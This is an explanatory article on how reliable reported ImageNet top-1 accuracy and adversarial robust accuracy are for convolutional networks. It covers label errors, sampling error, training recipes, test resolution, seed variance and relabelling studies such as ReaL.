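# How reliable are reported ImageNet accuracy and adversarial robustness for convolutional networks?

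## What do reported ImageNet accuracy and adversarial robustness measure?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, first released in 2009, that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name an object in a picture. Most comparisons use a subset called ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes such as "strawberry", "red fox" and "container ship". Reported accuracy is usually the percentage of 50,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most universally reported metric in visual recognition. Robust accuracy is the percentage that the classifier labels correctly even when an adversary may alter every pixel slightly. Interest in it dates from 2013, when experiments showed that changes almost invisible to a person can make an accurate classifier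 fail.

For most of this period the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks. Such a network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It multiplies each small patch of the grid, often three pixels by three, by the same set of weights, called a filter. A filter might, for example, give a high output wherever the picture has a vertical edge. The next layer applies filters to the outputs of the layer before it, and pooling steps between layers shrink the grid by keeping the strongest output in each neighbourhood. Filters in later layers therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as fur or a wheel. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

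Training sets a network's weights. For each training image, the software computes the loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a low score. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the pixels to find how to change the image to raise the loss. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, the best-known early example of a convolutional network. AlexNet has 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer.

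### The photographs and their labels

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together and arranges the groups from general to specific, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". The team sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Because the engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, the team also ran queries that added the name of a parent category if it appeared in the dictionary definition ("whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, though only about one search result in ten could be expected to show the right thing.

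Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw sets of candidate pictures with the definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked which pictures contained an object of that category. They were told to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, from which Deng and colleagues estimated how likely a picture was to contain the object given its votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a probability of 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the probability passed a threshold.

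The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one proposed class, and nobody asked them what else was in the picture or which of the 1,000 classes suited it best. A photograph of a desk that turned up in a search for computer mice could pass the vote and be labelled "computer mouse", even though it also showed a keyboard and a mobile phone. Volkov and colleagues point out that the search query typically determined the label, and that the labelled object is often not the most prominent one.

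The 1,000 classes come from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest that ran annually from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose them. No class may be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, so "dog" cannot appear beside "whippet". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. The list has not changed since, and it contains 120 breeds. Every class has equal weight in the test, so dog breeds account for 12% of any ImageNet score, and a classifier's skill with them matters far more to its ranking than it would in most uses.

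Russakovsky and colleagues also checked the labels of 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, which agrees with the 99.7% precision that Deng and colleagues had measured on the wider collection. Later checks with trained annotators and revised class definitions have given much higher error rates, about 12% in the count by Volkov and colleagues.

### Why the validation set serves as the test set

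Since 2012, ImageNet-1k has had 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The training images came from the existing ImageNet collection. The organisers gathered new photographs by the same method and split them randomly into the validation and test sets.

In the contest, teams could use the labelled validation images to compare versions of a program and choose settings. The organisers released the test images without labels and scored teams' predictions on a server. The test labels remain secret, except those from 2010. The validation labels are public, so anyone can compute a validation score in minutes on their own machine, and nearly all published ImageNet accuracies are validation scores.

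Because the split was random, the validation images are as fair a sample as the test images, but people use the two sets differently. A researcher who trains twenty versions of a network, scores them all on the validation set and publishes the best has partly selected for luck on those 50,000 images. The resulting rise in score is called adaptive overfitting.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Let $C_i$ be the original label of image $i$, the single class that ImageNet's makers assigned to it, and let $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ be the five classes to which the classifier gives the highest scores, in order. Over $N$ images,

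$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} = C_i], \qquad \text{top-5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i \in \{c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}\}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Error is 100% minus accuracy.

The contest used top-5 because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled only "strawberry". A classifier cannot determine from the image which of the two the label names, so the contest allowed five guesses without penalty. This rule also gives full credit to a classifier that cannot tell five similar terriers apart and lists all five, though the image itself is unambiguous. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a hierarchical error that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than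 confusing a dog with a ship. All the measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest kept only top-5.

Researchers now mostly quote top-1, partly because top-5 has little room left to improve. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives both figures for dozens of networks. Top-1 rises from 76.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, to 84.4% for ConvNeXt-Large, one from 2022, while top-5 rises from 92.9% to 97.0%. But using top-1 brings back the ambiguity. A classifier that ranks "apple" first for the picture of the apple and the strawberry scores zero on that image.

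Neither average shows the large differences between classes. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best top-5 accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had reached. It was 100% for 121 classes, including red fox and stingray, and as low as 59% among the hardest classes, which included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

### The rise in scores since 2010

The 2010 ImageNet contest winner used hand-designed image features and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet cut the error to 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next team, and within a year most entrants had switched to convolutional networks. By 2014 the winning error was 6.7%, low enough for Russakovsky and colleagues to compare the results with human performance.

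The usual starting point for top-1 accuracy is AlexNet's 56.5%. That figure comes from a later copy of the network, which, according to PyTorch, closely reproduces the published results with a simplified training recipe. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-1 error of 37.5%, or 62.5% accuracy, on the test images of the 2010 contest, which used a different set of classes. ResNet-50 reached 76.1%, and the best convolutional networks of the early 2020s reached about 85%. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should influence every other, have since overtaken them, though barely when ImageNet-1k is the only training data. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its largest transformer under that restriction, against 85.5% for earlier convolutional models. PyTorch lists a convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-L, at 85.8%, which would narrow the lead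 further.

Networks that score near 90% were trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. The benchmark-tracking site Codesota (2026) ranks CoCa, a Google model trained on images and text, first with 91.0%. Convolutional networks at this level score almost as high as the others. On the original labels of 48,114 validation images, Volkov and colleagues measured 89.8% for the convolutional EffNet-L2 and 91.3% for the transformer EVA-02.

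### Perturbations, threat models and robust accuracy

All of these are clean accuracies, measured on unaltered images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. Measuring resistance to such changes requires a threat model, which specifies the kind of change the attacker may make, its maximum size (the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$) and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute how the loss depends on each pixel, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the output.

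The most common threat model on ImageNet is white-box, with a budget of 4/255 for each colour value. Colour values are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, and may alter all values at once. In symbols, the limit is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no entry of the perturbation $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size. Another common rule limits the perturbation's overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. The two kinds of epsilon are on different scales. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and moving every one of them by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length 6.1. An epsilon of 3 is therefore a tight limit under the length rule but no limit at all under the per-value rule,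 where colour values run from 0 to 1.

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network predicts for image $x$, and $y_i$ for the label of image $x_i$. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\big].$$

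The altered image's colour values must also stay within the normal range. A perturbation of zero is always allowed, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also cannot rise as epsilon grows.

This quantity is very hard to compute because the formula covers every allowed perturbation. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 colour values can take up to nine whole-number settings, so the number of possible altered images can have more than 143,000 digits, far too many to test. An attack instead searches for one perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that image, but finding none does not prove that it is, because the search may have missed one. The accuracy that remains after any attack is therefore an upper bound on the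 robust accuracy in the formula.

Nearly all published robust accuracies on ImageNet come from running attacks, so they are upper bounds whose tightness depends on how well the attack searches for perturbations that fool the network. Suppose a network classifies 75 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack fools it on 20 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a different attack then succeeds on eight of the remaining 55 images, the figure drops to 47%, although the network has not changed, and a third attack might lower it again. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, image by image, that no allowed perturbation can succeed.

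### Sampling error

Fifty thousand photographs are a sample, and another sample from the same sources would have given a slightly different score. If a classifier is right with probability $p$ on images of this kind and the test contains $n$ independent images, the 95% interval around the measured score is approximately

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 80% on 50,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.35 percentage points, or ±175 images. Robustness tests often use fewer images, because an attack may have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times on each one. A robust accuracy of 60% has an interval of about ±1.4 points on 5,000 images and about ±3 points on 1,000.

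Russakovsky and colleagues instead calculated intervals for the contest by resampling. They drew 100,000 images at random, with replacement, from the 100,000 test images and recomputed each entry's score, at least 20,000 times. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.66%, and 99.9% of its recomputed values lay between 6.40% and 6.92%. The formula gives the same range when 1.96, the value for 95% intervals, is replaced with 3.29, the value for 99.9%. The ranges for that year's third and fourth entries, which had errors of 8.06% and 8.11%, overlapped almost completely.

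Testing two classifiers on the same images allows a finer comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between them. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports gains of 0.34 to 1.13 points on the full validation set for a method that does not change a network's trained weights. The smallest gain amounts to 170 images, about the same as the ±175 above. Whether it is distinguishable from zero depends on how many images only one of the two networks (original or modified) classifies correctly. If there are 5,000 such images, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1.96 times the square root of 5,000, or ±139 images, and the gain is distinguishable from zero. If there are 10,000, the interval is ±196 and the gain is not distinguishable from zero. Readers cannot work out the number of such images from the two accuracy percentages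 alone, so they cannot tell whether a difference of a few tenths of a point is distinguishable from zero.

These intervals account only for random variation in which images were chosen. Increasing the test set from 5,000 to 50,000 images would not correct wrong labels or help an attack find the kinds of perturbations it misses.

### Before trusting either number

To interpret a top-1 accuracy, a reader needs to know which images and labels were used. Volkov and colleagues compared models on the 48,114 images in which their annotators found an object from at least one of the 1,000 classes. Leaving out the other 1,886 may partly explain why they report 91.3% for EVA-02, while Codesota lists 90.1% for a version of the same model. The way images are resized and cropped also matters. PyTorch warns that there is no standard way to do this and that the wrong choice can lower accuracy. Readers also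 need to know the training data, because a network trained on billions of web images is not directly comparable to one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. They should also know how many versions the developers compared on the validation set before choosing one. For the most accurate models, the labels become the main difficulty. Peychev, Müller and colleagues argue in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that label noise and ambiguity make top-1 accuracy an insufficient measure of further progress.

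Papers should report robust accuracy with the full threat model: the kind of change, the epsilon and the attacker's knowledge. A network trained to withstand changes of 4/255 may fail at 8/255 or when the picture is rotated by a few degrees, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 measures neither case. Papers should also report clean accuracy, because defences commonly reduce it while increasing robustness. Most of all, readers need to know which attacks the testers ran, on how many images, and whether anyone designed an attack for that particular defence. Many defences that looked strong against a standard attack lost most of their robust accuracy against an attack designed for them.

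## How much does the training and testing procedure change the accuracy of the same network?

Besides its architecture, or arrangement of layers, a network's accuracy depends on how developers trained its weights and how testers prepared the images. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and 25.6 million weights, shows how much these choices matter because researchers have retrained it for years as a standard point of comparison. Its published top-1 accuracies range from 75.3% to 80.9% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and tested on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

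### ResNet-50 from 2015 to 2021

The table compares six training recipes for ResNet-50. V1 and V2 are the two sets of trained weights in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, and PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists both. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) developed A1, A2 and A3 in *ResNet strikes back* while looking for the best training procedure for an unmodified ResNet-50.

| Recipe | Passes through the training images | Training image size (pixels) | Share of the resized test image's shorter side kept | Top-1 |
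|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | 224 | 88% | 75.3% |
| torchvision V1 | 90 | 224 | 88% | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 95% | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 95% | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 95% | 80.4% |
| torchvision V2 | 600 | 176 | 97% | 80.9% |

The first two rows use the same training settings but slightly different networks. ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its grid at some points by moving a filter two positions at a time. The original network did this with a one-by-one filter, which skips three of every four positions. PyTorch's version, known as v1.5, uses a three-by-three filter, which covers them all. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* page reports a gain of about 0.5 points from this change, which is most of the 0.8-point difference in the table. The remaining rows all use v1.5, so their differences come from the procedure.

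### Longer training, augmentation and extra data

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) breaks the 4.7-point gain from V1 to V2 into twelve steps. Training for 600 passes instead of 90 added 1.8 points, the largest single gain. Five kinds of random changes to the training images (augmentation), such as blanking out a rectangle, blending two photographs (mixup) and pasting a piece of one photograph into another (CutMix), together added 1.1 points. Changes to the optimisation, such as a different schedule for the size of the weight updates and a running average of the weights, added 1.5. Using different image sizes in training and testing added the last 0.4.

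These shares depend on the order of the steps. PyTorch's developers warn that the 1.8 points overstate the effect of long training, because 600 passes with the old recipe would have gained much less. Without strong augmentation, a network sees nearly the same pictures on every pass and begins to memorise them. The A recipes support this warning, since A3 beats V1 by 2.0 points after only 100 passes on smaller images, while doubling the passes from A2 to A1 adds 0.6. Training with A1 takes 110 hours on four graphics processors, against 15 hours for A3. Such long training times help explain why many papers reuse old baselines.

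Extra training images have an effect of similar size. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, a page on a site that hosts trained models, compares many sets of ResNet-50 weights at the same test image size. Weights first trained on about a billion Instagram photographs score 81.2%, and weights that drew on a collection of 100 million Flickr images score 79.2%. The apparent benefit of more data is large compared with V1, but compared with V2, which used only ImageNet-1k, the Instagram weights score 0.3 points higher and the Flickr weights 1.6 points lower. The extra-data versions used older recipes, so this comparison does not measure how much the same photographs would add to a modern recipe.

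*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 published models. For 14 convolutional architectures, it compared versions trained only on ImageNet-1k with versions also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Average accuracy was 82% with ImageNet-1k alone and 84% with both. For 16 transformers, it rose from 81% to 84%. Only the transformers' gain was statistically significant at the 5% level.

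### From photograph to test image

ImageNet photographs have many shapes and sizes, so testers usually convert each one to a square before giving it to the network. The V1 procedure resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the colour values to the range used in training. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels becomes 341 by 256, and the central square covers 57% of it, so an object near the edge may be lost.

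V2 resizes the shorter side to 232 pixels instead, so the square covers 70% of the same photograph. PyTorch's developers found that this change alone raised accuracy by 0.22 points, without retraining. They tried sizes from 224 to 256 in steps of eight, chose the best on half of the validation images and confirmed it on the other half. The same size was best for three other networks.

Wightman and colleagues got a less reliable gain from changing the same setting. On their first trained copy of the A1 network, keeping 95% of the shorter side instead of 87.5% raised accuracy from 80.14% to 80.38%, and they adopted the change. Over ten trained copies, the averages were 80.24% and 80.18%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

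Resizing also requires interpolation, a rule for computing new pixels from old ones. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest pixels, bicubic uses sixteen, and nearest-neighbour copies one. PyTorch's developers found no significant advantage for bicubic or nearest-neighbour over bilinear, which both V1 and V2 use. The choice of test resolution affects accuracy much more than the choice of interpolation.

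### Why larger test images can raise accuracy

A convolutional network can process images of different sizes because it applies the same filters at every position and averages the final grid before the last layer. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, showed that a network is usually more accurate on images somewhat larger than those it was trained on, and traced most of the effect to the apparent size of objects.

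In training, the standard augmentation picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The average region covers 54%, as *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes. Enlarging part of a photograph to fill the frame makes the objects in it look bigger, and the test procedure does not enlarge them in this way. For a square photograph, let $\sigma$ be the side of the random region as a fraction of the photograph's side. The ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training is

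$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}},$$

where $K_{\text{image}}$ is the side of the resized test photograph (256) and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the side of the training image (224). Since the region's area $\sigma^2$ is equally likely to take any value from 0.08 to 1, $\sigma$ averages about 0.71 and the ratio averages about 0.8. An object that was 100 pixels wide in training is typically only about 80 pixels wide in the test.

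Making the test image 1.25 times larger restores the match. If the crop stayed at 224 pixels, it would cut off parts of the object, so Touvron and colleagues enlarged the crop as well. The calculation suggests a crop of about 280 pixels, and the best size they measured for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 was 288. The table gives top-1 accuracy for networks trained at four sizes, with no adjustment after training.

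| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 128 | Trained at 160 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.3% | 71.2% | 65.4% | 48.0% |
| 224 | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| 288 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| 384 | 69.6% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| 448 | 65.8% | 71.5% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

Every network is most accurate when tested on images larger than those it was trained on. Training at 160 pixels gives slightly better accuracy on 224-pixel test images than training at 224, and takes less time.

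Larger images also contain more detail, which could explain the gain without any mismatch in object size. To check, Touvron and colleagues trained networks on random crops of a fixed size, which do not enlarge objects. The network trained this way at 224 pixels scored 74.6% when tested at 224, 75.2% at 256 and 71.7% at 384. Its best gain over its score at 224 was 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the standard network. At 384, it scored 2.9 points lower than at 224, while the standard network still scored 0.7 points higher. Object size therefore accounts for most of the effect.

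As test images get larger, accuracy eventually falls because objects become too large and the last layer receives unfamiliar values. The network averages each feature over a seven-by-seven grid at 224 pixels and a fourteen-by-fourteen grid at 448, so the averages are less spread out at 448. Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the final layers at 384 pixels and reached 79.0% at that size. When they raised the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose and fell irregularly, with drops around multiples of 32, where the size of the final grid changes.

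Test resolution can reverse a ranking. At 224 pixels the V2 weights beat A1 by 80.9% to 80.4%, but Hugging Face lists A1 at 81.2% when the test images are 288 pixels wide. The larger images require about 1.65 times as much computation, so comparing A1 at 288 with V2 at 224 also gives A1 more computation. Correcting the mismatch between training and test resolution can even improve accuracy more than extra data does. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to the small convolutional network EfficientNet-B0 in a follow-up to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that has the same main title. The network reached 79.3% without extra data, 0.5 percentage points more than a version trained with 300 million additional unlabelled images.

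Testers can also run the network on several versions of a photograph and average its scores. A common form, which AlexNet's developers used, averages over ten crops: the centre, the four corners and a mirror image of each. In the 2019 study, averaging over two resolutions raised the adjusted ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.0% to 79.5%. Ten crops raised the accuracy of a larger network, PNASNet-5-Large, from 83.7% to 83.9%. Averaging is legitimate because it doesn't use the label, but ten crops require ten runs of the network, so ten-crop accuracy and single-crop accuracy describe different systems.

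### How many images would some crop get right?

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how often a network fails only because the photograph is badly framed. They resized each photograph to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and took nine crops at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid. If the resized photograph was smaller than the crop, they filled the rest with black. They counted the network as correct on a photograph if it gave the original label for at least one of the 324 crops.

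ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.8% with the standard crop to 96.8% when an image counted as correct if the network classified any of 324 crops correctly. AlexNet's rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. Taesiri and colleagues call the higher figures upper bounds. Picking the successful crop requires knowing the label, whereas a classifier in use must give one answer. The rule also allows 323 wrong answers per image, so, as with top-5 accuracy, a network can receive full credit without being able to tell similar classes apart. Guessing 324 different classes at random would succeed on 32.4% of the images.

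The results are still far above that baseline, so they are not just luck. The authors also found 36 crops that together gave ResNet-50 94.5%, against 3.6% for random guessing. But they chose those crops for their success on labelled images, which biases the result in the crops' favour. Framing clearly matters for many errors, and the authors suggest that newer networks improved largely by learning to focus on the right region. The experiment only weakly supports this, because it does not show that AlexNet could choose the right region if given a way to search. Even with the best crop for each image, AlexNet remains almost seven points behind ResNet-50.

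All the ImageNet-trained networks tested misclassified the same 0.39% of images at every zoom, after the original labels were combined with a corrected set. Some of these images were too dark or blurred, some showed an object in a rare form, some contained misleading shapes such as a shadow resembling a staircase, and others showed several objects when the labels named only some of them.

### Differences between random seeds

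Accuracy varies between runs of the same training procedure because each run starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained ResNet-50 with 50 seeds and obtained accuracies from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. To save computation, Picard started every run from the same trained network with a new last layer, and so expected the true variation to be larger.

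Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with 100 seeds and the A2 recipe. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. This matches the standard deviation found when training started from shared weights, so sharing weights had not hidden much of the variation, at least for this network. The best seed on the validation images was not the best on ImageNetV2, a separate test set of 10,000 images, which suggests that a seed's high score is mostly due to luck on particular images.

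With a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so chance alone would keep it within about 0.28 points 95% of the time. Picard notes that researchers widely treat a gain of 0.5 points on ImageNet as significant enough to publish. One ordinary run of each method would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. But developers who adjust a method many times and keep the best result are also trying many seeds, and Picard's best and worst runs differed by 0.44 points. Smaller leads are doubtful even without such selection. ViT-5's largest transformer leads the convolutional EfficientNetV2-L by 0.2 points, which different seeds could explain if these larger networks vary as much as ResNet-50.

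The same caution applies to PyTorch's twelve steps, because for most of them PyTorch compared the best of three runs with the best of three others. The 0.12 points from mixup are about as large as the typical random difference between two such results. The total of 4.7 points is far more than different random seeds could produce.

### Old architectures with new recipes

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as $f(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{N})$, a function of architecture, training and noise. When a paper compares a new network with an old published score, the two networks usually differ in both architecture and training. To separate these effects, Wightman and colleagues retrained older networks with their A1, A2 and A3 training recipes.

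| Network | Earlier score | Retrained with A1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 81.8% | 80.4% |

The second, third and fourth networks are modifications of ResNet-50, and their earlier scores were 0.6, 1.5 and 3.2 points higher than its score. With the same recipe, the second network scores 0.4 points lower than ResNet-50, and the third and fourth score 0.1 and 0.3 points higher, so most of the apparent progress came from training. *Revisiting ResNets* reached a similar result with a stronger starting point. Better training raised a ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to its architecture added another 1.2 points.

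Testing every network with the same recipe can still be unfair, because a recipe may suit one network better than another. A1 was designed for ResNet-50 and suits it, but lowers the scores of EfficientNet-B4 and ViT-B. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Each network beat the other when both used the recipe tuned for it, ResNet-50 by 79.9% to 79.6% and DeiT-S by 80.4% to 79.2%. When each network uses its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, but that comparison is fair only if both recipes were tuned equally hard. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular types of model attract more tuning, which makes them look better.

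Architectures did improve in other ways. Under the A1 training procedure, EfficientNet-B2 matches ResNet-50's 80.4% accuracy with about a third of the weights and a quarter of the arithmetic. ResNet-152 is more accurate than ResNet-50 under both old and new recipes, so greater depth also helps.

More recent comparisons suggest that newer models already have much of the benefit of better training. Hesse and colleagues compared the A recipes with standard training on 19 networks. Average accuracy was 80% with A1, 80% with A2 and 78% with A3, against 79% with standard training, and none of the differences was significant. The four-point gain for ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to how much a new recipe would improve a network that already had a good one. The recipes had much larger effects on other measurements. A1 raised accuracy under two common adversarial attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 of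 clean accuracy, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images, such as heavily compressed ones, from 0.50 to 0.06 of clean accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues also compared convolutional networks introduced since 2020 with transformers that had nearly the same number of weights, balancing the training methods in the two groups. Average accuracy was 81% in both. They advise caution because they could not match every detail, but the result does not support the view that transformers' architecture alone makes them more accurate.

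Old baselines still affect new results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy networks lose through adversarial training, which trains them on images altered to fool them. Thirty adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored on average 8.5 points below ordinarily trained networks of matching architecture. For torchvision architectures, Bunzel deliberately used the older V1 scores as the baseline. Using the V2 scores instead would increase the estimated loss for any robust ResNet-50 by 4.7 points. A baseline that isolates the effect of adversarial training would use the robust network's own recipe and data, without the adversarial images.

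### What two comparable scores must report

"ResNet-50, 80%" is too little information for a comparison. Authors should identify the network variant, the exact weights and the training data, along with the number of passes over it, the augmentation and the training image size. Even the code that loads the weights can be ambiguous, because PyTorch warns that the weights selected by its "best available" option may change between versions. In the current version, that option selects V2.

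Researchers need to state the test settings: the image size after resizing, the interpolation method, the crop size and the number of crops or resolutions averaged. If they tried several values for any of these settings, they should say which images they used to choose between them. To claim that one architecture is better, they also need to retrain the baseline with a similar amount of tuning and computation. Picard recommends publishing the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds. For gains of a few tenths of a point, the mean and standard deviation are essential, and three to five runs of each network give a much better basis for comparison than the best run of each.

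## How many ImageNet labels are wrong, and what happens to scores when they are corrected?

Annotators who re-examined all 50,000 validation images rejected about 12% of the original labels. Other estimates range from about 6% to 16%, because teams examined different images and disagreed about what makes a label wrong. Correcting the labels raises the accuracy of the best convolutional networks by only about one percentage point, partly because these networks learned from training labels with the same flaws and often predict the labels that annotators reject.

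### Kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a wrong class. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder, a rattlesnake of the American deserts, labeled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look nearly identical to a non-expert, and the annotators identified this one by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The original workers answered yes or no to whether an image contained a given class, which was unlikely to expose such errors. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people the same question about several classes per image and recorded each class's selection frequency, the share of annotators who said yes. On nearly 40% of the images, some other class had a selection frequency at least as high as that of the original label.

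Sometimes both classes are present, because many photographs show several objects. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that "car wheel" and "sports car" are separate classes, though nearly all photographs of sports cars show a wheel. Other classes overlap or duplicate each other. ImageNet separates "laptop" from "notebook", which now mean the same thing. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that starts fires by focusing sunlight, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, which have their own class.

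Some ImageNet photographs show nothing from the 1,000 classes. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the images labeled "tiger cat" include small wild cats such as ocelots or margays, which have no class of their own. They also include many tigers, which belong in the separate "tiger" class. OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, classified 24% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

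The training and validation images of a class can also differ. Most training images of "canoe" show canoes, but all 50 validation images show kayaks. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, a problem that correcting labels cannot fix. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they took the validation images only from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training images came from several sources.

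In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label. A network that memorises these training images will get the validation copies wrong. After Vasudevan and colleagues removed the training copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, but its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The gain was about 106 images, or 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, which random variation between training runs can hide.

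### How four teams relabelled the images

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced the Reassessed Labels, or ReaL, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They started with 19 classifiers and chose six whose suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five computer vision experts had given to 256 images. They kept the original label without human review when all six classifiers agreed with it, as happened for about half of the validation set. For the other 24,889 images, five paid raters judged whether each suggested class was present. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater's answer, because non-experts often cannot tell species apart. The procedure accepted at least one class for 46,837 images and none for the remaining 3,163, which ReaL excludes from scoring.

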